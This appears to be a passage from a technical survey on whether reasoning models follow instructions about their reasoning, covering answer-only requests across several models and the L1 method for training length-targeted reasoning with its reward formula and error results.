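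| Model | GSM8K: bare answers when told not to reason | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | MATH: bare answers when told not to reason | MATH: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

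Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept their accuracy because they mostly did not follow the instruction. (The table omits Gemini because the strict measure also counts signs of hidden reasoning, which is probably why none of its responses qualified as bare answers.) On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was about 85% with or without the instruction, so a user could have had the shorter answer without losing accuracy.

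The extra reasoning takes time and uses tokens, which users of commercial models generally pay for. It can also break software that expects a single letter or number. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that, on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,395 tokens with thinking on and solved 63% of the problems. With thinking off, it still averaged 4,062 tokens and solved 24%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens and solved 7%, but it also differs from Qwen3-8B in ways other than how much it reasons.

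Lei and colleagues warn that a model that returns only an answer may still be reasoning in a hidden channel, in which case the user waits while it generates tokens they never see.

### L1: training a model to reason for a stated length

A less drastic request is to limit the reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions such as "Think for 1000 tokens." They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model, and added a random target between 100 and 4,000 tokens to each mathematics problem. Training used GRPO with this reward:

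reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

The length covers the whole response, including the solution after the trace. With a target of 1,000 tokens, five possible responses would earn:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 |
| Correct, 1,200 tokens | 1 − 0.0003 × 200 = 0.94 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.40 |
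| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 1,200 tokens | 0 − 0.0003 × 200 = −0.06 |

A correct answer earns more than a wrong answer of exactly the target length, unless the correct one misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens (1 / 0.0003). The reward therefore favours correctness and mainly uses length to separate responses that are equally correct. The length term also gives GRPO a training signal when a group's responses are all correct or all wrong, as long as their lengths differ.

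A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly the maximum length, more if it is shorter, and less if it is longer. With the same factor of 0.0003 and a maximum of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer would earn 0.62 at 600 tokens and 0.44 at 1,200.

On mathematics problems, the average response length of the version trained on exact targets was within about 3% of the target. This average understates the error in individual responses because long and short ones cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, so a typical response to a 1,000-token target would miss by about 180 tokens. Another 500 training steps reduced the root-mean-square error to 10%.

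Control was weaker on subjects outside the training data. The average error was 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge questions. The extra training reduced these to 11% and 24%. Errors on general knowledge were largest when the target was high, probably because long reasoning helps little on those questions.

Length control itself reduced accuracy only slightly. The model scored about 1 point lower than a version of DeepScaleR trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length targets. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than a method that forces the reasoning to stop at the limit, presumably because it had learned to finish within the limit.

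Shorter reasoning still led to more mistakes. In one example, the model had to find the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. With a target of 512 tokens, it set up the problem correctly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, so its answer was wrong. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it added correctly and got the right answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in long responses as in short ones.

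These results show that training can make a model follow at least one kind of instruction about its reasoning. They are only loosely comparable with ReasonIF's, because Kwon and colleagues counted any trace over the word limit as a failure, while L1's error measures how far a response is from the requested length. Other developers have adopted L1's method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes training a larger model with both of L1's rewards and limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

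Learning to follow a length target did not make L1 good at following other constraints. When Fu and colleagues tested both versions of L1 on MathIF, each met all the constraints on its answer only 19.8% of the time. DeepScaleR, the model both were trained from, scored 14.5%, so the training may have helped slightly, but the difference is only about two standard errors. A closely related model scored 19.1% after Fu and colleagues trained it with a 1,000-token cap, so shorter responses alone could explain the difference.
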